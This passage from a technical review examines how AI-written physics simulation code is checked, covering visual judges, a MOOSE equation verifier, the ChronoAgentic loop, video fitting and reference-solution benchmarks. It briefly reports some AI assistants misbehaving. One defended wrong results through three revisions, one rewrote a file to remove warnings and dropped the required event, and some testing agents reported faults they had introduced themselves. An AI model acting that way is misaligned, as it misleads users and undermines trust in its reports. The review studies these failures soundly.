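But the human raters checked the same visible qualities as the judge. They were two doctoral students in computer vision, and their instructions covered visible motion but not numerical accuracy or equations. A program with the wrong strength of gravity or twice the right viscosity would pass both the judge and the raters if the motion looked right. The study therefore shows that the model didn't learn to fool the judge about appearances, but it couldn't have detected whether the model learned to write good-looking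 animations with wrong numbers.

One of the published examples shows how far apart the two can be. A ball leaves a ramp 1.2 metres high, moving horizontally at no more than 3 metres per second, inside an enclosure 2 metres long. The scenario says that it "travels for 1.6 seconds before landing". On Earth, a ball that starts out horizontally falls 1.2 metres in

$$ t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 1.2}{9.8}} \approx 0.5 \text{ seconds} $$

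To stay in the air for 1.6 seconds, the ball would need gravity weaker than the Moon's, and at 3 metres per second it would travel 4.8 metres, well past the end of the enclosure. A program would match the request if it simply moved the ball along a curve for 1.6 seconds, but not if it solved the equations of motion correctly.

Wang and colleagues say that SimuScene doesn't measure numerical accuracy and that they designed it for uses such as teaching and quick prototypes. For future work, they suggest adding signals from physics engines and programs that check the objects' trajectories.

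## Checking the equations that the code states

Animations of the insulated copper rod and the rod that loses heat through its surface look much alike, but the code for the second rod has an extra term. Anyone who can read the equation from the code can find the mistake without running anything. Song and colleagues wrote a program that does this for MOOSE, the simulation platform on which they measured how often language models solve the wrong problem. They call the program a verifier, but in this report's terms it performs an intent check.

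### Reading the equation off the input file

A MOOSE user writes an input file that lists the ingredients of the problem, and MOOSE assembles the equations and solves them. The main ingredients are Kernels. The MOOSE documentation page *Kernels System* defines a Kernel as "a piece of physics", meaning one or more terms of the equation.

MOOSE works with a rearranged version of the equation, the weak form. For the rod, this means multiplying every term by an arbitrary smooth function $\psi$, integrating along the rod, and integrating the conduction term by parts:

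$$ \int \psi\,s\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}\,dz + \int k\,\frac{\partial \psi}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial z}\,dz + \int \psi\,w\,u\,dz - \left[\psi\,k\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial z}\right]_{\text{ends}} = 0 $$

The solver looks for the temperature $u$ that makes this sum zero for every allowed $\psi$. Each integral comes from one Kernel, and the boundary-condition entries set the conditions at the ends.

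| Entry in the input file | What it contributes | Physical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| HeatConductionTimeDerivative | $\int \psi\,s\,\partial u/\partial t$ | The metal stores heat |
| HeatConduction, conductivity 400 | $\int k\,(\partial\psi/\partial z)(\partial u/\partial z)$ | Heat flows along the rod |
| CoefReaction, coefficient 4,000 | $\int \psi\,w\,u$ | The surface loses heat |
| DirichletBC on the left, value 40 | $u = 40$ | The heater |
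| DirichletBC on the right, value 0 | $u = 0$ | The cold block |

The verifier, which needs neither a solver nor an AI model, translates the code back into equations. A lookup table gives the term for each type of Kernel, and the verifier finds the coefficients in the file's material properties. It lists the terms, boundary conditions and initial conditions, and notes whether the problem is steady or changes over time. Then it compares this list, item by item, with a list for the requested problem.

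Small changes to the rod's file show what is at stake. All four versions below are valid input.

| Change to the file | Problem it now states | Middle of the rod settles at |
|---|---|---|
| None | The requested one | 15 degrees |
| Delete the CoefReaction entry | No heat loss from the surface | 20 degrees |
| Delete the right-hand DirichletBC | The far end is insulated | 21 degrees |
| Change 4,000 to −4,000 | The surface heats the rod | 28 degrees |

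The third version has no entry that insulates the far end. MOOSE treats a boundary with no condition as insulated, so a forgotten entry can change the problem.

Two files can also state the same problem in different ways. Two conduction entries of 150 and 250 are equivalent to one of 400, so the verifier adds them before comparing the files. Numbers must then agree to within one part in a million. The verifier marks each item as satisfied, violated or unresolved. An item is unresolved if, for example, its coefficient comes from a tabulated function or its Kernel is missing from the lookup table. The verifier never counts an unresolved item as a match.

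*MOOSEnger* describes an AI agent that writes MOOSE files. In the paper's tests, a language model makes this comparison on the finished files and returns a pass or fail with an explanation. The verifier's advantage is that it gives the same answer every time and identifies the exact item that differs.

### Testing the verifier

Song and colleagues tested the verifier on altered copies of the 220 expert-written files in MooseBench, their benchmark. Some alterations changed only how the file expressed the physics, for instance by renaming a variable or splitting one term into two. The verifier accepted all 962 of these rewrites. A simpler program that compared the entries directly would have rejected 742 of them.

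Other alterations, such as deleting a term or doubling a coefficient, changed the physics. The verifier accepted none of these 1,313 mutations. It flagged 1,286 and left nine unresolved, and in the other 18 the deletion left no equation to reconstruct. Song and colleagues also solved a sample of the altered files. All 77 rewrites gave the original solution, while 75 of the 80 mutations they could compare gave a different one.

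These results are good evidence that the verifier detects differences between two files, but weaker evidence that it interprets each file correctly, because it translates both with the same lookup table. If the table had the wrong sign for surface loss, the verifier would make the same error in the expert's file and the model's file, and they would still match. To guard against this, Song and colleagues traced the table's entries to MOOSE's source code and documentation, covering 762 of the 766 terms in the expert files.

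The experts made mistakes too. A revision corrected the signs of 38 reaction terms in 34 of the 220 files. In MOOSE, a positive coefficient means that a reaction uses something up, which is easy to get backwards. The last row of the rod table shows the same mistake.

### How often the wrong problem runs

Each of the 220 requests describes a physical problem in technical English without MOOSE vocabulary. In one, a substance with a diffusivity of 0.1 square metres per second spreads through a one-metre square for two seconds, with zero concentration on the left, a constant inflow on the right, and insulation above and below. Nearly half the requests are about heat conduction, and the hardest combine several processes.

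| Model | Files that ran, out of 220 | Passed every check | Only unresolved items | Violated the expert's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From the request alone* | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 | 27 | 59 (41%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 33 | 13 | 66 (59%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 30 | 6 | 55 (60%) |
| *After writing a specification* | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 132 | 39 | 18 | 75 (57%) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78 | 17 | 9 | 52 (67%) |
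| GPT-6 Luna | 110 | 29 | 8 | 73 (66%) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 143 | 37 | 9 | 97 (68%) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 133 | 75 | 18 | 40 (30%) |

Writing a specification first hardly changed GPT-5.4's share of wrong files. Two small open models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, produced only 9 and 8 files that ran.

A file counted as "ran" if MOOSE began solving before its first error, or reported no error within two seconds. This is a loose standard, but the result is much the same for files that ran to completion. Among those from the first three rows, 39 to 56 percent were wrong, depending on the model.

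Of the 180 wrong files in the first three rows, 104 had a wrong coefficient, 83 had a wrong boundary condition, and some had both. In only 7 files, the sole difference from the expert's version was the size of the domain or the time span. Wrong coefficients are hard for a visual judge to catch because they often change only how fast or how strongly something happens.

Checks on the physics of the output can miss such errors too. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes an AI system that simulates underground carbon dioxide storage. The system checks that the increase in stored gas equals the amount injected. A file with the wrong injection rate can pass this check because the two amounts still match, so the system separately compares the rate with the one requested.

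The violations usually changed the answer. Song and colleagues solved the three models' files for 98 of the requests, and 120 of these 294 files finished and could be compared with the reference solution. The error exceeded 1 percent in 56 of the 63 files with violations and in 6 of the 48 that had passed every check. The median error was 193 percent for the files with violations and about 0.004 percent for those that had passed.

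Two of the exceptions were files that passed every check but were about 100 percent off. Both stated the right equations, but the substance reacted within a layer about 0.3 millimetres thick, and the cells in these files and in the expert's versions were 3 to 16 times wider than that. As a result, neither the files nor the expert's versions gave accurate solutions. A grid refinement study would have revealed this problem, which the verifier can't detect. The verifier also wrongly flagged a file that described an elastic bar with an equivalent diffusion equation.

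Song and colleagues changed one rule after they saw the first numerical results. The verifier now ignores the initial guess in steady problems, since it usually doesn't affect the answer. Under the old rule, 48 to 66 percent of the files that ran would count as wrong, instead of 41 to 60 percent. The numerical comparison barely changes, with large errors in 56 of the 66 files that fail and 6 of the 45 that pass.

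### Repairing code against a misread request

The audit compared each file with an expert's version, which a working system doesn't have. Such a system needs another statement of the requested problem, and the easiest source is the language model. Song and colleagues tested whether the verifier's output still helps when the language model supplies that statement.

Each of seven models first turned the request into a specification, a structured list of terms, coefficients and conditions. It then wrote an input file using both the request and the specification. The no-feedback version kept this file as it was. In the other three versions, the model could revise the file once. In the self-check version, it received only an instruction to review the file against the request and the specification. In the runtime-log version, it received MOOSE's output from running the file. In the report version,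 it received the verifier's list of differences between the file and the specification.

One report for GPT-5.4 listed a diffusion coefficient that was 1 and should have been 30. It separately listed a boundary condition that the verifier couldn't read, with a warning that such items might already be correct.

Song and colleagues scored every file against the expert's version. The score, from 0 to 1, is the share of checks that the file passes, weighted so that serious errors count more. A missing time derivative, for example, counts almost six times as much as a wrong coefficient.

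| Model | Score with no feedback | Change after self-check | Change after runtime log | Change after report | Report minus self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.811 | +0.004 | +0.008 | −0.033 | −0.037 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.620 | +0.005 | +0.017 | −0.013 | −0.018 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.759 | +0.004 | +0.016 | −0.045 | −0.048 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.798 | +0.018 | +0.007 | +0.042 | +0.024 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.793 | +0.021 | −0.019 | +0.004 | −0.017 |
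| Qwen3-14B | 0.193 | +0.060 | +0.038 | +0.070 | +0.011 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.236 | +0.052 | +0.062 | +0.076 | +0.024 |

The report was the most precise feedback, but it lowered the average score of three models. The differences in the last column are statistically significant for every model except GPT-6.1 Terra and Qwen3-14B. The Qwen models improved with every kind of feedback, mostly because many of their first files were too broken for the verifier to read.

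The harm came from errors in the specifications. Suppose a model leaves surface heat loss out of its specification for the copper rod, but includes it in the file because the request mentions a bare rod. The verifier correctly reports that the file has a term missing from the specification. The model then deletes the term, which makes a correct file wrong.

GPT-5.4 mini's score fell after the report in 35 cases. In 28 of them, the report listed a mismatch with the specification, the model removed it, and the file then had new violations of the expert's version. The same happened in 30 of the 54 cases where GPT-5.4's score fell. The self-check used the same specifications, but this happened only twice for GPT-5.4 and never for GPT-5.4 mini. Checking only whether the files ran would not have revealed the damage, since 143 of GPT-5.4's files ran after the report and 138 after the self-check.

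To confirm the cause, Song and colleagues corrected the specifications of three models in stages and repeated the repairs. The table shows the report's score minus the self-check's.

| Share of specification errors corrected | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.037 | −0.018 | −0.048 |
| One third | 0.000 | +0.025 | −0.021 |
| Two thirds | +0.026 | +0.041 | −0.001 |
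| All that could be corrected | +0.038 | +0.047 | +0.012 |

The models saw the corrected specification in both versions but made little use of it in the self-check. As its specification improved, GPT-5.4's score rose by only 0.011 with the self-check, compared with 0.086 with the report. When the verifier used the expert's specification, all four models tested, including GPT-6 Sol, scored higher with the report than with the self-check.

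A few errors can do harm. The median specification had only two errors that Song and colleagues could correct. Average accuracy was also a poor guide to how much the report would hurt a model. GPT-5.4 wrote the most accurate specifications of the seven models but was among those that the report hurt most.

The average effects are small and come from a single revision with the models' step-by-step reasoning turned off. When Song and colleagues weighted all checks equally, no difference changed direction, but those for GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Sol were no longer significant. A loop with more rounds could do more damage, because a model that keeps removing mismatches brings the file closer to its specification, including any errors in the specification.

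An earlier experiment found the same problem in ordinary programming. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, had models from 2024 write tests for their own programs and then repair the programs that failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet at first solved 89.0 percent of a set of short Python problems. Two rounds of repair with reliable tests raised this to 94.5 percent, but two rounds with its own tests lowered it to 79.3 percent. Only 57 percent of the test sets it wrote were entirely correct.

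The bad feedback lowered Claude's score to 86.6 percent when it reported only that a program had failed its tests. The larger drop occurred when the feedback also included the expected output, which was sometimes wrong.

### Criteria that a visual loop writes for itself

Shende and Camburn's loop has the same structure, but it uses criteria instead of the specification and a visual judge instead of the verifier. Their Gray-Scott simulation failed an energy criterion that was itself wrong, which is equivalent to an error in the specification.

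Song and colleagues' experiment suggests that a better judge could make such errors more harmful. A less accurate judge may miss that correct code violates a wrong criterion and leave the code alone, while an accurate judge will reliably report the violation. Nobody has tested this on a visual loop, so the size of the effect is unknown, but anyone who improves the judge should also check the criteria.

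*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls a specification sound if it accepts correct results and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. A developer could test a visual loop's criteria for both properties by running them on simulations whose correctness is already known. A published Gray-Scott solution would fail the energy criterion, so the criterion isn't sound. If the criteria for the copper rod accept both the insulated and the leaky version, they aren't complete.

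Experts can miss such gaps. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that finds the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no duplicates, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". But an automatic test found that an empty result would always satisfy the specification. A criterion that no part of the rod may get hotter than the heater has the same weakness, because a rod that never warms up would pass.

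### Where a better specification can come from

These tests can't establish what the user wanted. Lahiri points out that only the user can judge whether a specification is right. The practical question is how to get that judgment without making the user write the whole specification.

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they disagree. It shows the user an input with a possible output and asks whether that output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40 to 84 percent. A simulation system could similarly write several specifications for the copper rod. If only some included heat loss from the surface, it could ask whether the rod is bare or insulated. The user can answer that without knowing numerical methods.

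The system could also show its assumptions. Taverniers and colleagues use fixed rules to fill in many of the details a request leaves open, and their system logs each default with a reason. The log doesn't cover choices the language model made while writing the rest of the file, so some assumptions can still go unnoticed.

For established physics, published equations can supply part of the specification. Chiang and He (2026), in *False Summit and Silent Drift*, describe how a researcher with no experience of MOOSE used GPT and Claude to simulate graphene growing on copper foil. Gas containing methane enters a furnace at 300 kelvin, heats up to 1,273 kelvin and expands about fourfold. Both assistants transported the methane with a term that is correct only for gas of constant density. With $Y$ for the methane fraction and $\mathbf{u}$ for the gas velocity, the term expands to

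$$ \nabla \cdot (\mathbf{u}\,Y) = \mathbf{u} \cdot \nabla Y + Y\,\nabla \cdot \mathbf{u} $$

The last part is zero if the density is constant. Where the gas expands, this part removes methane that no reaction has used. The computed methane fraction fell to as little as 27 percent of its inlet value, in a pattern that looked just like real consumption at the copper surface.

Another version omitted the factor that slows graphene growth as the surface fills up. This and other mistakes made the surface fill about 200 times too fast. Claude defended the wrong results through three revisions with a sophisticated argument about the relative speed of reaction and transport. A term-by-term check of the surface reaction against published rate equations revealed the errors.

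Chiang and He also gave the assistants four instructions from the literature, including the correct transport term. The final stage then needed 91 percent fewer prompts with GPT and 64 percent fewer with Claude. Both kinds of failure still occurred, and the results come from one researcher's work on one project.

Even with a good specification, a repair can remove something the user asked for. In an early version of Taverniers and colleagues' system, a model rewrote a whole input file to get rid of warnings about an event. The new file left out the event, which had driven the calculation, and the simulator stopped without taking a time step. When a user supplies the file, the system now allows only local edits and checks that the required content is still there.

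### Formats that hide the equation

The verifier needs a format in which each entry has a fixed mathematical meaning. Shende and Camburn's loop generates free-form Python, where surface heat loss might be one line inside a loop or part of a larger array operation. No lookup table can cover every way to write the heat loss, although language models can often find faults by reading such code.

A loop could avoid the problem by having the model write in a language that states equations term by term. Song and colleagues name FEniCS, FreeFEM and FiPy as candidates for the same kind of comparison. OpenFOAM, which many AI systems for fluid dynamics use, doesn't expose its equations in this way and would need a different method.

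Even in MOOSE, the verifier doesn't check the coordinate system. Chiang and He's project initially treated the furnace tube as symmetric about its axis, although the copper foil lay off-centre, and the model later had to be rebuilt. The verifier also can't measure numerical error or compare the equations with a real rod. If the user asks for an insulated rod, a file without heat loss at the surface passes, even if the real rod is bare.

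The check is much harder when a script mixes physics with procedure, as in scripts for LAMMPS, a widely used program for simulating the motion of atoms. Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, asked eight models to write LAMMPS scripts for three tasks, ten times each. Software checked the syntax and ran the first ten time steps. Checking the physics required a separate checklist for each task, with items such as crystal size, temperature and heating rate. Experts applied the checklists by hand to the scripts from the five older models, while the figures for the three newest models come from automatic checks.

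| Task | Passed the syntax check | Fully correct as written |
|---|---|---|
| Bring an aluminium crystal to room temperature | 76 of 80 | 58 of 80 |
| Heat nickel until it melts | 69 of 80 | 23 of 80 |
| Fire a niobium projectile at a niobium target | 48 of 80 | 1 of 80 |

Newer models improved more in syntax than in physics on the hardest task. The share of scripts that passed the syntax check rose from 74 percent for models released before 2026 to 91 percent for newer ones, but the only correct projectile script came from GPT-5, released in 2025. A common mistake was to enter the projectile's speed of 2,000 metres per second as 2000 instead of 20, the correct value in the script's units. These projectiles flew a hundred times too fast.

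Holbrook and colleagues then let two models use the automatic checks while they wrote, and five of the six resulting scripts were correct. The sixth, a projectile script by Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed every automatic check even though its simulation box was 3.3 times too large in each direction. An expert found the error, which would also have shown up in a picture of the system or in its thermodynamic quantities.

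## Checking the numbers that the simulation produces

Besides an animation, a simulation can save the positions, speeds and temperatures it computed, and a critique loop can check those numbers directly. Xie and colleagues left this step to future work. *ChronoAgentic* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the numbers and also shows the video to a VLM. The system turns a one-line request, such as a cork dropping into a glass of water, into a program for the Chrono physics engine.

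### A VLM that describes but does not decide

One AI agent writes a plan that lists the objects, their sizes, the time step and the expected motion. The user can correct this plan before a second agent writes the program, which makes the loop less likely to repair the program to fit a misread request.

The system runs the program in three passes and stops at the first failure. The first pass computes the motion without drawing anything and records each object's path. The second draws one still picture per camera to check the layout, and the third records the full video.

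Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the video and the plan's objectives, and describes which objects are visible, whether they overlap and what moves. It doesn't give a verdict because, as Wang and colleagues write, a vision model "cannot observe forces and should not guess at them".

An ordinary program scans the recorded paths for possible errors. It looks for values that are not numbers, objects that jump a long way in a single step, and quantities that never change. It also flags objects that sink steadily, keep rattling against each other or never come to rest.

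A review agent compares the scan, the video description and the plan. It has to check a claim from one source against another before it orders a repair. For example, if Gemini describes the scene as frozen, the review agent checks the recorded paths for movement. Shende and Camburn's judge rejected slow convection as "static", but a similar check on the salt concentrations would have shown that they were changing.

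When the fault is real, the code agent makes one targeted change and the passes start again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the system reports that it is blocked and gives the cause, whereas Shende and Camburn's loop returns its highest-scoring version.

A dining-room scene shows why the video is still useful. Gemini's description of an early version mentioned that the apples had flown out of their bowl onto the floor and that one chair faced away from the table. The apples flew out because the engine uses simplified shapes for collisions, and the bowl's simplified shape filled part of its hollow. The code agent replaced that shape with an open box. A general scan of the recorded positions can't detect that the apples belong in the bowl, because their positions look normal once they have come to rest on the floor.

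The scan also misses smooth motion with a wrong coefficient. One test request is for a pendulum that air resistance gradually slows. Suppose its swing should halve every 20 seconds, but the program doubles the damping, so the swing halves every 10 seconds. After a minute the swing has shrunk to 1/64 of its original size instead of 1/8. Every value is a number, nothing jumps, and the pendulum settles as it should. The video also looks right, because real pendulums slow down at many rates. To catch the error, someone would have to notice the coefficient in the plan or the code, or compare the recorded swing with the expected decay.

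### What the 82.5 percent measures

Wang and colleagues tested ChronoAgentic on 80 requests from PhyWorldBench, a benchmark for AI video generators. For each request, the benchmark lists the objects and event that must appear, and the physical behaviour that must be visible. A VLM checked each finished video for every item, with a yes or no answer. The table shows how many videos passed.

| Category | Physical behaviour correct | Everything correct |
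|---|---|---|
| Object motion | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Interactions between objects | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Energy conservation | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fluids and particles | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Rigid bodies | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Light and shadow | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Deformation and elasticity | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Scale and proportion | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Total | 71 of 80 (88.8%) | 66 of 80 (82.5%) |

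The best of ten AI video generators got everything correct on 52.5 percent of the same requests. That comparison favours writing code over generating video, but it doesn't show how much the scan or the VLM's descriptions contributed, because the video generators have no physics engine.

The 82.5 percent also comes from a visual judgement. The VLM that scored the videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also described them inside the loop, so the loop could already have removed the faults this model notices. The scores never went back into the loop, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap may explain part of the lead. They also admit that such a judge "scores appearance, not dynamics", since it can't read a contact force or a friction coefficient from a video.

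The perfect score for energy conservation therefore means that ten videos, including several of pendulums, looked right to Gemini. The recorded paths would allow a direct test. For a frictionless pendulum with a bob of mass $m$, speed $v$ and height $h$, the total

$$ E = \tfrac{1}{2} m v^2 + m g h $$

should stay constant, and a few lines of code could measure how far it drifts.

Some of the 14 failures had little to do with physics. Chrono draws snow, paint and lava as separate spheres, so these three didn't look like continuous material to the judge, even where their motion was plausible. A fourth request had contradictory criteria, which required an icicle to bend but also not to bend visibly before it broke. In a fifth, the program built a twig from rigid pieces that couldn't bend, but the judge still did not accept that it had snapped without bending.

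The cork simulation failed more seriously. The program represented the water as a solid transparent block and calculated buoyancy with a formula, so the cork bobbed but couldn't move the water. The internal review had accepted this version, as it had the other 13 that later failed. Wang and colleagues explain every failure, but they don't compare the 66 passes with known answers, so the number of false acceptances is unknown.

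### Agents that choose their own tests

A fixed scan looks for the same few signs in every simulation, but an agent could write new tests for each program. Berman and colleagues tried this with their 32 simulation programs and the faulty version of each. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash first judged each program by reading it. The models could then take up to six actions, either changing and rerunning the program or analysing numbers it had saved. They could not view images.

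Running the programs helped most when the model's first judgement was weak. Gemini 2.5 gained 9.3 percentage points in accuracy with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. Gemini 3.7, at its high reasoning setting, started at 93 percent and gained only 1.9 points. The table compares Gemini 2.5 with reasoning turned on and Gemini 3.7 at its high setting.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
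| Average number of actions | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Faulty program rated above its correct version, before running | 15% | About 0% |
| Faulty program rated above its correct version, after running | 6% | About 0% |
| Correct rejections with a false claim about the code | 21% | 3% |
| Correct rejections that missed every real fault | 31% | 0% |

The last two rows matter most for repair. In one faulty program for Burgers' equation, a simple model of how shock waves form, the update step had a reversed sign. Gemini 2.5, without reasoning, ran the program and detected that its values soon stopped being numbers. It correctly labeled the program invalid but attributed the error to the calculation of the shock's speed, which was correct. A code-writing model that applied this critique would change correct code and leave the reversed sign in place.

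Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded these explanations by comparing the faulty code with the original. A human expert checked 20 of its grades and agreed in 18 cases on whether the explanation had found none, some or all of the faults.

Gemini 3.7 also made mistakes. In one case, a wave program contained an extra forcing term that violated conservation laws. The model overlooked the term when it read the code, then ran a numerical check and accepted the program because the saved values matched the expected ones within its tolerance. But according to Berman and colleagues, the check tested behaviour that the faulty simulator had produced, so the agreement was meaningless. A test of total energy would probably have exposed the extra term, because the expected result doesn't depend on the code.

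An agent that rewrites a program to test it can also introduce a fault and then report that fault as if it had been in the original. This happened in early trials, so Berman and colleagues show the model the original code again before it gives its final answer.

When the code contained misleading comments taken from a program for a different equation, Gemini 2.5 without reasoning recognised only 25 percent of the correct programs as valid, even after running them. Gemini 3.7 was much less sensitive to such changes.

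A separate experiment suggests that some models give computed numbers too little weight. Berman and colleagues gave eight open-weight models sets of four accounts of the same system: the code, the equation, a description in words and a table of computed values. At most one account in each set was wrong. The models reported a conflict in 47 percent of the sets where all four agreed. When the code was wrong, they identified the correct table of values as the error in 21 percent of cases, more often than either of the other correct accounts.

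### Fitting a program to a recording

Neither ChronoAgentic's scan nor the tests by Gemini used measurements of a real object. In *Code as Worlds* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent writes a program to reproduce a moving scene from a video. *BWM-Forge* (2026), a paper on simulated worlds for robots, summarises the process: the agent proposes a mechanism, builds a model, and revises it based on the differences between simulation and observation.

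Vision software first tracks the objects and estimates their distance from the camera. The agent then chooses their masses, friction and starting speeds, and a physics engine computes the motion. The system draws the result from the original camera's position and compares it with the recording at selected frames, measuring differences in colour, depth, outline and path. The agent uses these differences in its next revision. It gets five rounds, and if no version is close enough, the system rejects the agent's explanation of the scene.

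The simulation code will probably need some revision. In *VisPhyWorld* (2026), a test with 209 scenes, models described videos accurately but had difficulty writing code that reproduced them in line with the laws of physics.

Five rounds of the *Code as Worlds* loop matched the recorded objects' positions and paths more closely than the best of five independent attempts, as measured by object overlap and path similarity. This is a fairer test than Shende and Camburn's comparison with a single attempt. It shows that the feedback helped beyond allowing extra attempts, although the loop received feedback on much the same quantities that the comparison measured.

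The loop adjusts the program until its output matches a real recording, so this is calibration. Validation would still require a recording the loop had not used.

A close match also doesn't prove that the forces are right. *Code as Worlds* can run its programs in an animation engine, which places objects directly and computes no forces. The loop still did better than independent attempts, whichever engine was used.

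Even when a program does compute forces, fitting can hide the wrong law. Suppose a puck starts at 1 metre per second on a thin film of oil, which slows it at a rate proportional to its speed. Its position after $t$ seconds, in metres, is

$$ x(t) = 5\left(1 - e^{-0.2t}\right) $$

The agent wrongly assumes dry friction, which slows the puck at a constant rate $a$:

$$ x(t) = v_0 t - \tfrac{1}{2} a t^2 $$

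If the recording lasts one second, the agent can fit it closely with a starting speed $v_0$ of 0.997 metres per second and a deceleration of 0.181 metres per second squared. The fitted and real positions stay within about 0.4 millimetres of each other during that second, which is less than a pixel if 1,000 pixels cover a metre. But the fitted model stops the puck at 2.7 metres, while the real one keeps gliding towards 5 metres.

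*Asking the World* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes two steps to reduce this risk. It first fits a model by trying many parameter values and searching near the best ones. If a mismatch persists, it can change the type of model, for example from a rigid body to a soft one when the object in the video visibly deforms. This wouldn't help with the puck, because the mismatch is too small to see.

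The second step is to use the fitted model to answer questions about events that the video doesn't show, such as where the puck comes to rest. The answer to that question would reveal the wrong friction law. The agent uses Gemini 3 Flash, so the table compares the agent with Gemini 3 Flash answering directly from the video. The first two rows use computer-generated videos of colliding objects from the CLEVRER benchmark.

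| Question | Gemini 3 Flash alone | With a fitted simulation |
|---|---|---|
| What happens next? | 42.7% | 88.6% |
| What would happen if something were different? | 16.6% | 75.2% |
| Three kinds of question about 60 real videos | 33.3% | 71.7% |

This is better evidence than a close fit because the answers were not used in the fitting. It is still a modest test of accuracy, since a model can correctly predict that two objects will collide but be far off about when or how hard. The real videos were also difficult, with 60 percent of predictions about a toy car's motion correct.

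*VisualPatchWorld* presents a method that uses short experiments to determine the form of the law before fitting its parameters. For the puck, one experiment would be enough to tell dry friction from oil. If someone pushes the puck off at 2 metres per second instead of 1, dry friction slows it at the same rate as before, while oil initially slows it twice as fast. A laboratory with a puck can run this experiment, but an agent with only the one-second recording can't.

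### Scoring the error against a reference solution

When a trusted answer exists, measuring the error is simple. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) contains 645 problems, from heat flow to elasticity, and a hidden reference solution for each. For most of them, the researchers chose the solution first and worked out the problem from it, as in the method of manufactured solutions. An AI model writes a program, and the benchmark compares the program's values $u$ with the reference values $u_{\text{ref}}$ at fixed points:

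$$ e = \frac{\lVert u - u_{\text{ref}} \rVert}{\lVert u_{\text{ref}} \rVert} $$

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. The error must be no more than ten times that of a separate baseline program, so if the baseline's error on a problem is 0.1 percent, the limit is 1 percent. The program must also take no more than three times as long to run as the baseline.

For the copper rod, this measure distinguishes the two versions. Once the temperatures settle, the insulated rod differs from the rod with surface loss by 18 percent, well above a limit of 1 percent.

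Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *CFDLLMBench*, set a looser limit for 24 programming problems in fluid dynamics and related fields. They square the errors and don't take the square root at the end:

$$ \text{NMSE} = \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum y^2} $$

Here $y$ is the reference value and $\hat{y}$ the program's value. A program gets full marks for accuracy if this number is at most 10 percent, which corresponds to an error of about 32 percent on the PDEAgent-Bench scale. The insulated rod scores 3.4 percent and would get full marks, so the limit is too loose to detect missing heat loss that makes the middle of the rod a third too warm. Somasekharan and colleagues defend the limit as grounded in engineering practice.

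They also require the error to fall when the cells and time steps get smaller. The settled insulated rod should fail this test, because finer cells don't bring it closer to the leaky one. But the test doesn't check how fast the error falls, so a program with the wrong equation could pass if finer cells happened to move its answer slightly towards the reference. Measuring the order of accuracy, as Roy recommends, would be stricter.

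The best model met all three criteria (running, accuracy and convergence) on only 14 percent of the 24 problems. In another part of the suite, which requires complete input files for OpenFOAM, a system of several cooperating agents achieved the best result, 34 percent. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence of what current ones can do. Somasekharan and colleagues name FEABench as the most similar earlier benchmark. It tests whether AI agents can solve such problems with COMSOL, a commercial simulation package.

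PDEAgent-Bench has results for newer models, though stronger ones have come out since. The table shows the share of programs that ran, were accurate enough and finished in time, for three software libraries.

| Library | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one attempt | GPT-5.4, one attempt | GPT-5.4, up to three attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOLFINx | 54.1% | 46.0% | 59.8% |
| Firedrake | 32.4% | 38.0% | 43.7% |
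| deal.II | 32.3% | 19.2% | 26.8% |

Programs that ran were often still wrong. With Firedrake, 40.2 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs ran but were too inaccurate, and 32.4 percent passed.

As feedback, GPT-5.4 received error messages or the stage at which the program had failed, but not the reference solution. Most of the improvement came from repairing crashes, wrong output formats and misuse of the libraries. Feedback helped less when a program had an unsuitable numerical method or a badly stated problem. Some of the gain may come from having three attempts instead of one.

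Learning that a program failed on accuracy already helps considerably, but a system working on new problems couldn't provide that feedback in the same way because it has no reference solution. It could instead run the program on a manufactured problem first, or measure how the answer changes on finer grids.

### Pictures and numbers from the same starting code

None of these experiments shows whether a model repairs the same faulty program better after seeing frames or numbers. ChronoAgentic uses both, but Wang and colleagues don't report results with either removed. Berman and colleagues gave their agents only text and numbers. Gandhi and colleagues found that plots worked better than summary statistics, but their agents were looking for a better model of some data instead of repairing a faulty simulation.

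PDEAgent-Bench already has most of what such a comparison needs. Researchers could take programs that run but are too inaccurate and give identical copies to four groups. The first would receive rendered frames and a VLM's criticism. The second would receive computed quantities, such as the total heat and the change in the answer on a finer grid. The third would receive both, and the fourth only an instruction to try again. Every group would get the same number of revisions, and researchers would score the results against the hidden reference solution.

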